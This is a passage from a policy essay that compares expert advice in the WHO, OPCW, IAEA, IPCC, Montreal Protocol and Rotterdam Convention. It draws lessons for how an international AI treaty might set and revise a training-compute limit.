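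The larger difference is that physics fixed the relation between magnitude and yield at each test site, while the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. The rock under Kazakhstan was the same in 1988 as in 1976, so calibration data that arrived twelve years late could still correct the readings from every earlier test. Even at the threefold yearly gain that MIRI's drafters assume, an exactly correct estimate of capability from compute would be as far off after one year as the uncorrected readings from Kazakhstan.

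Countries could also change the relation between a nuclear test's yield and its seismic signal by testing in a cavity, much as distillation lets a developer get more ability from a small training run. But cavities were hard to build. An American project planned to build one for $3.2 million, for a test of only 0.1 kilotons, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction. A better training method, by contrast, can spread to other developers as soon as someone publishes or steals it.

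AI scientists therefore can't take twenty years to prepare, as the seismologists did, but they could start before there is a treaty. American and Chinese institutes could each train a series of small models with known amounts of compute, exchange them and test them by a method agreed on beforehand. A thousand H100 chips could train a 10^22 FLOP model in about seven hours. If the exchange depended on ratification, as it did under the 1974 treaty, the two sides might have no shared data when their legislatures most wanted to see it.

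## What happens when experts advise one official who decides?

In the test-ban talks, governments chose the seismologists and received their findings. In some other fields, the head of an international agency chooses the scientists and hears their advice first. Under MIRI's drafts, the testers would similarly report to a director-general, who could change the compute limit for thirty days.

Experts have long advised the directors-general of three international agencies. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the director-general consults an expert committee before deciding whether a disease outbreak is an international emergency. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the director-general receives scientific advice, but governments make the decisions. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the director-general's advisers recommended a number that has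 guided nuclear inspections since the 1970s, although no treaty contains it.

### A divided committee and a new virus

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* set out how the organisation declares an emergency. The director-general appoints a roster of experts, and every member country may add one. When a serious outbreak begins, the director-general selects an Emergency Committee from the roster, mainly for expertise but with some regard for geographical balance. The committee elects its own chair and gives its view. The director-general then makes the final decision and does not have to follow the majority.

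The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020. Its chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that the 16 members had split "50/50, even", according to ContagionLive. That day China announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked the committee to meet again the next afternoon.

Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths to the second session. The virus was spreading between people, and each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others, according to a preliminary estimate. The committee remained divided. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, given the decision's "restrictive and binary nature", according to a later statement by WHO (2020). Tedros mentioned the committee's division when he announced that he would not declare one (quoted in Healio's *WHO* (2020)).

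A week later, confirmed cases in China had risen fourteenfold to 7,711, though some of that increase probably came from wider testing. China had 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases between them. The committee now agreed that this was an emergency, and Tedros declared one on 30 January.

An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January. It also found that many governments did little during February even though WHO had already issued its highest alert. An earlier declaration might therefore have changed less than one would expect from the case numbers.

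The delay still shows a weakness in the procedure. When the experts split evenly, Tedros could have decided either way, but he treated the split as a reason to wait. The Regulations don't say what he should do when his advisers are divided, so in practice the default was to do nothing. For a compute limit, that default would favour whoever wanted to keep training.

The committee's members also had only two options. Some may have wanted a stronger warning short of a full alert. On 23 January the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, and it repeated the request a week later. An agency that can only ban or permit would put its advisers in the same position.

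Tedros and the committee also depended on China for most of their evidence, and the Regulations require the director-general to consult the affected country before declaring an emergency. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations Emergency Committee* (2020) praises the Chinese leadership's "commitment to transparency" and presents the declaration as a sign of support for China. WHO had good reason to be polite to China because it needed China's data. This doesn't prove that politeness caused the delay, since half the committee had its own reasons for waiting.

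### Overruling the majority

Two and a half years later, Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox, although most of his advisers opposed it. From the start of 2022 to 20 July, 72 countries had reported 14,533 cases and five deaths. The Emergency Committee met the next day, with 15 of its 16 members taking part.

WHO's report of the meeting (2022) says that members could not reach a consensus, but it doesn't say how many were on each side. Tedros gave the numbers when he declared monkeypox an emergency on 23 July. Nine members had been against and six in favour, according to both Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022) and Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency*, which accounts for all 15 who attended. The phrase "no consensus" therefore understated the opposition, since a clear majority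 was against. The Conversation (2022) called it the first time that a WHO director-general had declared an emergency without his advisers' support.

The two sides seem to have largely agreed on the data. Members in favour argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the legal definition because it was extraordinary, threatened other countries, and might need a coordinated response. They also expected more waves of cases, and some felt a moral duty to gay and bisexual men, the main group affected outside Africa, who had also suffered most in the early years of AIDS.

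Members who opposed a declaration replied that WHO's own assessment of the global risk hadn't changed since June, that the disease was usually mild and that 12 countries had most of the cases. Many of their other objections were about the effects of a declaration, which might increase the stigma on gay men, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and lead people at low risk to demand scarce vaccines.

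Those are serious concerns, but a virologist has no special authority on most of them. An accountable official should make judgements such as whether to accept a risk of stigma in return for more money and attention. Tedros therefore had a reasonable case for overruling the majority. His case would have been much weaker if nine of his 15 advisers had told him that the virus wasn't spreading.

Outsiders can make this distinction only because WHO published the arguments on both sides. The report is a good model in that respect, though it doesn't record which members held which view or how many found each argument convincing. If the director-general of an AI agency overruled the testers, she could also publish both sides' arguments, and the council would then know whether she had rejected a measurement or a piece of advice.

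### What the amendments changed

WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in 2025. The director-general still makes the final decision but must now send all countries the evidence behind it and the names of the committee's members. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* lists these disclosures among the changes meant to improve accountability.

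The amendments also created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reprints the definition. An infectious disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid international action across whole governments and societies.

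In 2020 the committee asked for a level below the existing alarm, but the new level is above it. So a committee as divided as the one in January 2020 would still have to choose between yes and no.

The Regulations give more protection to another group of advisers, the Review Committee, which advises on amendments and long-term recommendations. Nobody may change its report without its consent. Members who disagree may attach their own opinion with reasons, and the director-general has to pass the committee's views on to member states. The Emergency Committee writes only a brief summary after each meeting. It has less time, but a dissenting member could still write a one-page opinion in an evening.

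### How Novichok got onto the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any chemical as a poison weapon, whether or not anyone has named it. Its annex sorts particular chemicals into three schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules because its chemicals have few or no uses except as weapons. Negotiators knew that these schedules would become outdated, much as the drafters of AI treaties expect a compute limit to.

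Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the director-general set up a Scientific Advisory Board, whose members serve as individuals. The Board has 25 members, who may serve at most two consecutive three-year terms, according to *Briefing to States Parties* (2019) by Tang and Curty, its chair and vice-chair. It elects its own leaders and reports to the director-general, who must pass its reports and his response to the OPCW's Executive Council. The council therefore sees what the scientists wrote as well as the director-general's opinion of it, which MIRI's *Tentative Draft* doesn't guarantee.

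The Board's largest test came from Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments wanted to protect their intelligence sources and feared that a published list would teach others what to make. The Board looked into Novichoks in 2011 and found no public information that it could verify.

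On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any schedule. At the end of April, the director-general asked the Board for advice, and twelve members volunteered to work on it.

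They finished in nine weeks. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) summarises the advice, which the OPCW has not published in full. The Board identified several related families of chemicals and found no established peaceful uses for them. It found almost no data on how toxic they were and urged governments to share what they knew. It also recommended considering whether to change the schedules.

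Only a member state may propose that change, so neither the Board nor the director-general could start it. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that several countries, including Russia, had not fully realised this when they called on the OPCW's staff in April to take up the question. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal in October.

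### Twenty months for a technical change

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if a single country votes against it. If none does, every country that voted in favour must then ratify it. Article XV provides an easier route for technical changes, including any change to the list of chemicals. One objection can delay such a change but can't block it. The table shows how this route worked for the joint proposal.

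| Step | Time allowed | The joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A member state makes a proposal | No limit | October 2018 |
| The director-general evaluates its consequences | 60 days | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council recommends a decision | 90 days from the proposal | 14 January 2019, in favour |
| Any country may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
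| If anyone objects, all member states decide | Next annual conference | 27 November 2019, adopted |
| The change takes effect | Usually 180 days after notice of approval | June 2020 |

Russia dissociated itself from the council's decision in January but did not block it. It had also made a rival five-part proposal. The first two parts covered some of the same Novichoks, and the third added one more. The fourth covered two families of carbamates, unrelated poisons that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The OPCW's staff judged that the chemicals in the fifth part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

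The council rejected all five parts in February 2019 because Russia had submitted them as a package. Many delegations had been content with the first four, according to CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). In April, Russia challenged the approval of its rivals' text and Burundi challenged the rejection of Russia's package, so the annual conference had to settle both challenges.

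In September, Russia dropped the fifth part. At the conference in November, the chair put both proposals forward together, and the conference adopted them without any country asking to speak. CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) describes the delegates applauding. Costanzi and Koblentz consider the adoption a victory for diplomacy because Russia and its accusers agreed on the first change to the list.

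The scientific work helped produce that agreement. Costanzi and Koblentz think Russia gave up the fifth part because the staff's assessment had left it without support. A published set of criteria and a technical verdict on each part gave both sides a way to compromise without discussing who had poisoned the Skripals.

But the process was slow. Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect around October 2019, eight months earlier than it did. The delay may also have helped Russia. A country doesn't have to declare a site it dismantled before the new rules applied, and Russia had announced a month after Britain's accusation that it would demolish the institute where Soviet chemists had reportedly developed Novichoks.

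The new list also proved incomplete. In August 2020, two months after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that wasn't on it. Most of the new entries cover Novichoks with one type of chemical branch, while the agent used on Navalny apparently had another, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control*. Russia's third part had added only one compound with the second type, and Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April 2020 that leaving out the rest of that compound's family created a dangerous loophole.

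The Convention could tolerate such a gap because using Navalny's poison was illegal whether or not it was on the list. A compute treaty that banned only training runs above a certain size would have no general rule to cover smaller ones. Delay would also weaken it much more. In the twenty months between the joint proposal and its entry into force, a fixed cap would loosen about sixfold if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about twentyfold if it improved sixfold.

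The Board's scientists took only nine weeks of the more than two years between the Salisbury attack and the new list. The longest delay came earlier, when governments that knew about Novichoks went some twenty years without telling the people whose job was to advise on them. An AI measurement team would have the same problem if companies or governments kept their best training methods secret from it.

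### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA's inspectors check that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Under the standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, they should detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material in good time, but the agreement doesn't define how much is significant.

The agency needed a number to plan inspections. In 1975 the director-general created the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which the agency's founding statute doesn't mention. The director-general appoints its members, mostly specialists from countries with nuclear programmes, who serve as individuals. On the group's advice, the agency adopted 8 kg of plutonium as one significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

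The 8 kg figure affects much of what inspectors do. Broadly, they aim to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing, and they visit sites with smaller amounts less often. Like a compute threshold, the figure relies on a proxy for danger.

Critics have long argued that the 8 kg figure is too high. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6.2 kg of plutonium, and the US government has said publicly that 4 kg is enough for a bomb. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published estimates of how much plutonium bomb designers of different skill levels would need.

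| Explosive yield | Plutonium needed with low skill | With high skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3 kg |

Cochran and Paine concluded that the agency's "significant quantity" was too high and should be cut from 8 kg to 1 kg. They estimated that someone who diverted just under 8 kg could make seven small bombs, each about a fifteenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

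The agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", and says that the figure allows for unavoidable losses in processing and manufacture. A country that starts with 8 kg and loses a little over a fifth would have enough left for a Nagasaki bomb. The figure is therefore reasonable for a country's first weapon, built to a 1945 design.

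That answer doesn't address the main criticism, because losses of a fifth can't explain an eightfold gap and bomb-makers can recover much of the scrap. The definition also covers what can't be excluded, which should mean planning for a skilled designer. Cochran and Paine have the better argument on the physics, although the right figure depends on which bomb-maker and which yield the agency wants to guard against. That choice is partly political, but an expert committee presented it in a way that made it look technical.

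The 8 kg figure has probably lasted because of cost and practicality. A lower figure would mean more frequent visits to more sites, and member states kept the agency's budget almost flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003. In the largest plants, inspectors can't reliably detect a loss of 8 kg. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its yearly accounts have an error of 1%, or 80 kg. For inspectors to detect a loss 95% of the time with only 5% false alarms, the missing amount would have to be about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kg. That is 33 significant quantities at the present figure and would be 264 at the figure Cochran and Paine propose.

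Inspectors also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks, so they don't rely on the accounts alone. But a lower number would draw attention to how far the accounts fall short, and countries that run such plants have little reason to want that. The agency would also have to explain why it had called the old figure adequate. The number isn't in a treaty and has no expiry date, so no rule forces anyone to review it.

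A compute cap could become fixed for similar reasons. Lowering it would mean treating smaller groups of chips as capable of a dangerous training run, including some that inspectors have no practical way to find. An agency might then prefer to defend a cap it could enforce, even if the evidence supported a lower one. The consequences would be worse than with plutonium, because the amount needed for a bomb changes slowly. If the IAEA's figure is eight times too high, it has been wrong by roughly that factor for decades, whereas a compute cap that was correct when set could be that far off within two years.

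### The pressure on one person

The strongest argument for a single decision-maker is speed. Tedros took two days to overrule his committee on mpox, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's members took thirteen months to agree on a few families of poisons with no known peaceful use. It is also clear who is responsible when one official decides, as Tedros did when he declared the mpox emergency and when he waited in January 2020. The 8 kg figure has lasted partly because hardly anyone outside the field could say who is responsible for it.

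When one official clearly makes the decision, that official is also easy to blame. In April 2020 President Trump suspended American payments to WHO and accused it of accepting China's assurances too readily. Tedros, WHO's director-general, had depended on Beijing for information and on Washington for money, and declaring an emergency sooner might have brought him into conflict with Beijing instead.

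In an earlier, more extreme case, the OPCW's member states dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil. In 2002 he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have sent his inspectors there while the United States was considering an invasion. The American government accused him of mismanagement and campaigned for his removal. Member states voted him out that April by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, less than two years after unanimously giving him a second term. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he didn't get his job back.

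Expert advice gives such an official some protection from criticism. In January 2020, Tedros could point to a divided committee, and the OPCW's staff could reject part of Russia's proposal by citing published criteria. This protection is weaker when the official chose the experts, because critics can say he picked people who would agree with him. The mpox vote is decent evidence against that suspicion at WHO, since Tedros had selected the committee and most of its members opposed him.

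The director-general of an AI agency would probably face stronger pressure than any of these officials. WHO's emergency recommendations aren't binding and lapse after three months unless its director-general renews them, and the head of the OPCW can't add a chemical to the list. Under MIRI's drafts, the AI agency's director-general could stop a company's training run the same day, perhaps in one of the two countries whose support the treaty most needs. The *Tentative Draft* would let two-thirds of the council recall her, and Bustani's opponents won 87% of the votes cast when they removed him as head of the OPCW.

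## What happens when experts advise assembled governments?

Under many treaties, scientists report to a conference of governments instead of to one official. Some draft AI treaties would also leave the final decision on a compute limit to governments meeting together.

Three environmental regimes give experts different roles in government decisions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports what scientists know and leaves all decisions to separate negotiations. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, expert panels report on the danger and on what industry could achieve, and governments can then change a limit for every member. Experts have the most direct role under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, because their committee recommends a specific decision to governments. Even so, governments have not acted on the committee's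 advice on asbestos for about twenty years.

### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC dates from 1988 and has 195 member countries. It does no research of its own. In each cycle, hundreds of unpaid scientists review the published studies and write three main reports, covering the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. A shorter synthesis follows.

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments agree on an outline, schedule and budget, and nominate experts. A bureau of scientists elected by governments then chooses the authors. Other experts usually have eight weeks to review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what changed and why.

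Governments "accept" the full report without debating its wording, but they "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The approval meeting often lasts a week or more, and any country can object to any sentence. The authors attend and check that each change still matches the full report. If delegates can't agree on a sentence, they usually drop it.

### Putting numbers on words

Readers can interpret a word like "likely" in very different ways, so the IPCC gives such words fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes two scales. Confidence, which is not a probability, runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Each term on the likelihood scale stands for a range of probabilities.

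| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A compute team could use both scales. In the earlier hacking example, the team could not say whether a ban at 10^24 FLOP would keep models below a 50% success rate. If it calculated a 45% chance that the ban would do so, it could report this as "about as likely as not". The guidance does not allow that phrase to stand in for "we don't know", so a team with no basis for any probability would instead describe the evidence as limited and the agreement as low.

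The labels work less well for catastrophes. A 9% chance and a 2% chance that the cap permits a model able to help someone start a pandemic both count as "very unlikely", though a government might accept only the 2% chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer figures where authors have them, and encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with severe effects. A compute team should probably use the words only alongside numbers.

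The guidance also warns that groups of experts tend to converge on one view, become overconfident in it and stay too close to earlier estimates. One remedy, which takes almost no effort, is for each author to write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. A compute team could do the same before each review of the yearly efficiency gain, because published estimates of it differ so widely that the first number anyone mentions could easily sway the group.

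### Does government approval weaken the findings?

The best evidence that governments change the advice experts give them comes from Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how fast emissions had grown in each group. Several governments objected to the grouping, and delegates removed the figures. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had also cut nearly three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject, because any government could remove text it was uncomfortable with.

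The figures and Stavins's chapter stayed in the full report, so anyone could still read the findings there, but few ministers read past the summary.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Katharine Mach and three colleagues compared draft and approved summaries from the same round of reports and found that the text generally grew longer during approval because delegates asked for more detail. Several of the researchers had helped run the assessment, so they weren't neutral, but anyone can repeat the comparison. In 2021 every government present, including those of Saudi Arabia and Russia, approved a sentence calling it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. Approval seems to do the most damage to findings that assign responsibility to particular countries, and less to those that describe the physical world.

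Defenders of the process say it commits governments to the science. The Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), a Quaker body that observes IPCC sessions, describes the result as "a line of accountability". A delegate who has approved a sentence will find it awkward to call it false later. Keating (2026) writes in *Q&A* that experts also credit the fifth round of reports with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goals.

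Approving a report's summary commits governments to less than it seems to. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN's annual climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. They could decline to draw conclusions from the report without having to claim that the science was wrong.

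A compute estimate would be awkward to approve line by line. The sentence "models trained with 10^24 FLOP can break into half of the test networks" describes the world, but it also implies that a particular company must stop a particular training run. Under a consensus rule, an American or Chinese delegate could press for a wider range of error until the estimate could be used to justify any limit. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN AI Panel keeps governments further from its work than the IPCC does.

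### Three years of argument over ten months

IPCC governments also need consensus on when to publish, and they haven't had it since January 2024. The current, seventh cycle of reports should inform the Paris Agreement's second "global stocktake", a review of progress that ends at a summit in late 2028. Some governments want all three main reports out by then, while others want one or more to come later.

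Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, describes two camps in the dispute over the timeline. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want publication by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time, so that poorer countries can review the drafts properly and take part. Poorer countries do lack staff, but the poorest countries have the fewest reviewers and, as a group, want the faster schedule. Concern for reviewers therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the resistance.

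IPCC meetings have become difficult even on minor points. In Bangkok in March 2026, governments spent much of the first day arguing about the agenda. They failed to approve the minutes of three earlier sessions because Germany and France wanted them to show who had said what. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records India's reply that the number of countries for or against a position doesn't matter in a body that works by consensus.

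The sixth attempt to agree on a timetable was in Addis Ababa in October. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained at the end. The fastest would publish the last main report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. Even the fastest would deliver only one of the three reports before the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks and called the meeting a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session.

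When the talks resumed online in December, governments agreed on a 2027 budget but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the work on physical science, calling the IPCC's cheerful announcement "misleading" because the work will continue under very difficult conditions. Skea had said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the postponement has already slowed the schedule, as some countries wanted, without their having to persuade the others or win a vote.

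The United States has dropped out of these disputes. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). A country can't formally leave the IPCC, but it can stop taking part, and the US government had mostly done so already. In March 2025 it missed a session for the first time, and that year it nominated no authors for the new reports and paid nothing. It had previously provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal counts 55 authors at American institutions who are still working on the reports, nominated by others and privately funded.

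The scientific work can therefore continue without a major government, but American officials won't be committed to the next summary because they won't have approved it. Climate reports can survive that serious loss, but a compute treaty would probably fail if the United States or China didn't accept the evidence as its own.

### A date that governments could change for everyone

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. The negotiators expected the science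 to change, so they included a way to revise the limits.

Article 6 makes governments reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. There are now three panels, covering the state of the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet light on health and nature, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, because they know which replacements work. This creates a conflict of interest, but universities lack the engineers' knowledge.

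Governments can then change the treaty by amendment or adjustment. They need an amendment to control a new chemical, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016, for example, they adopted an amendment on HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products and turned out to warm the climate. The United States didn't ratify it until 2022.

An adjustment changes the limit or the date for a chemical that the treaty already controls. Governments must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. The change binds every member six months after the UN's formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. A country that objects can avoid the change only by leaving the treaty.

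Under the 1987 version of the rule, a change needed the support of two-thirds of the members, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the members' total use of the chemicals. The biggest users could therefore block a change if they acted together. This version did not require separate majorities.

In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. They later used an adjustment to bring that date forward for developed countries.

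| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 1991 | The science panel reports that ozone is also thinning in spring and summer over heavily populated latitudes. The technology panel finds that developed countries could end almost all use between 1995 and 1997. |
| February 1992 | President George H. W. Bush promises to end American production by the close of 1995. European governments soon make a similar promise. |
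| November 1992 | Governments meeting in Copenhagen move the deadline from 2000 to the start of 1996. |
| September 1993 | The new date becomes binding on every member. |
| January 1996 | The phase-out takes effect, with exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. |

The panels reported how much damage was occurring and how soon industry could stop, but left the choice of date to governments, which picked one inside the range that the engineers considered possible. At the same meeting, governments adopted an amendment to control more chemicals, including methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. The amendment needed ratification, and China didn't accept it until 2003. If the new date for CFCs had needed ratification too, some countries would have stayed outside it for years.

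The Montreal Protocol is the strongest precedent for letting governments use scientific advice to revise a number in a treaty. Governments have adjusted it several times in response to new evidence, without reopening the rest of the text. MIRI's *Tentative Draft* similarly separates technical changes from amendments.

The Protocol also lets governments adjust how they count. It multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by a number for how much ozone a tonne destroys:

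controlled amount = tonnes × ozone-depleting potential

The ozone-depleting potential is 1 for the most common CFCs and 10 for halon-1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, so 100 tonnes of that halon count as 1,000 tonnes. Governments can adjust these potentials as the science improves. A compute treaty could similarly give post-training more weight than ordinary training. If the weight were 10, a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and 8 × 10^22 of post-training would count as 1.3 × 10^24, above the ban threshold in MIRI's drafts. When post-training methods improved, members could raise the weight without changing the threshold. Scientists would still have to measure the right weight, which would differ between skills.

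The precedent has two weaknesses. Almost two years passed between the panels' reports and the date the adjustment became binding, about as long as it took to add Novichoks to the list of chemical weapons, and that is too slow for a compute cap. The voting rule is also untested, because governments have always reached consensus on adjustments. The possibility of losing a vote may have made reluctant countries more willing to compromise, but nobody knows what would happen if two-thirds of the members imposed a burdensome change on a great power.

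Even so, the Protocol has lasted. Every UN member state has joined it. Trump's memorandum of January 2026 orders US withdrawal from the IPCC and the main UN climate treaty, but not from the Protocol.

### Twenty years of advice on asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only kind still mined on a large scale. All kinds cause cancer. The WHO attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos at work, mostly from exposure decades earlier.

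The Rotterdam Convention keeps a list of hazardous chemicals that companies may export only if the importing country has had the chance to refuse them. Adding chrysotile to the list wouldn't ban it. Before a chemical can be listed, at least two countries in different parts of the world must have banned or severely restricted it for health or environmental reasons. Governments nominate the 31 experts on the Chemical Review Committee, which checks whether the evidence behind those bans or restrictions meets the Convention's criteria. If so, the committee recommends listing the chemical, and the conference of governments decides.

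The committee's predecessor first recommended listing chrysotile in the early 2000s. The conference has considered it at every meeting since 2006 but has never agreed, because listing requires consensus. Canada, which exported nearly all the asbestos it mined, led the opposition in 2011. The next year, Quebec's government stopped supporting the industry, the country's last mines closed for good, and Canada announced that it would no longer object. But Russia, the world's largest producer, had joined the Convention in the meantime, and at the 2013 conference it opposed listing along with several other countries, including Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe.

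The latest conference met in Geneva in spring 2025 and again left chrysotile asbestos off the list. It added the pesticide carbosulfan and some products containing fenthion, another pesticide, that a few countries had blocked since 2015. Objectors can therefore change their minds eventually, but the asbestos producers show no sign of doing so.

The experts did what the treaty required, and better evidence would probably change little. Opponents mainly fear that listing chrysotile would be a step towards a worldwide ban and would drive away customers, though they also dispute how dangerous it is when workers handle it carefully. In 2017 a group of African countries proposed letting a three-quarters majority list a chemical when consensus failed. The conference didn't adopt the proposal, which the countries that benefit from the present rule had strong reason to resist.

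### Why ozone and asbestos turned out differently

| | CFCs | Chrysotile asbestos | Large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | A few chemical companies, mostly in rich countries | A few countries, led by Russia | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | Good, and often from the same companies | Good, but from other companies | Smaller or specialised models for some uses |
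| Who is harmed if one producer continues | Everyone, including that producer | Mainly workers who handle it, many of them in importing countries | Everyone, if the treaty's drafters are right |
| Rule for tightening | Two-thirds, with separate majorities of rich and poor countries | Consensus | A council majority or American and Chinese agreement, depending on the draft |

Ozone-depleting chemicals and asbestos both had few producers, so that can't explain the difference. Having few producers helped with ozone because a handful of companies could change most of the world's supply, but with asbestos it took only a few countries to block a decision.

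The voting rule matters. In May 2015, the members of the Rotterdam Convention met in Geneva during the same two weeks as the members of the Stockholm Convention, a separate treaty on long-lasting poisons. Most countries belong to both. The Stockholm treaty allows a vote if consensus fails, and its members voted 94 to 2 to restrict pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. The Rotterdam members, who could not vote on listings, again failed to list chrysotile. The comparison is imperfect because the Stockholm treaty lets some countries stay outside new restrictions, so losing a vote affects them much less. In 2019, the Rotterdam members voted 120 to 6 to adopt a procedure for dealing with countries that break the treaty, a matter on which their rules allowed a vote.

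A good voting rule isn't enough to keep a limit strict if an industry has no acceptable replacement for the restricted product. Under the ozone treaty, governments moved up the phase-out of methyl bromide in developed countries to 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said the alternatives didn't work well enough for them, and the United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 use. The treaty and voting rule were the same as for CFCs, but the substitutes were worse, and the limit was much looser in practice.

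It also matters who sells the substitutes. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could sell their replacements, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. An asbestos mine can't switch to making cement boards with cellulose fibres. Canada changed its position only when it had hardly any asbestos industry left to protect.

For AI, the voting rule is the easiest feature to copy, since the drafters of a new treaty can choose any rule they like. They could require separate majorities of the countries that train large models and of those that don't, much as the ozone treaty does with rich and poor countries, so that neither group could impose a limit on the other. But the first group might consist mainly of the United States and China, which would make the rule close to the double veto that Scher and colleagues propose. A rule that let other countries outvote the United States or China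 would look stronger, but the outvoted country could leave, as it could under the ozone treaty.

The other features are less encouraging. An AI company that can't train larger models could still sell smaller ones, or better services built on its existing models, but these don't replace what investors and armies expect from the next generation. In that respect, large training runs are more like methyl bromide than CFCs, with much more at stake. No government thought that giving up CFCs would leave it weaker than a rival in a war.

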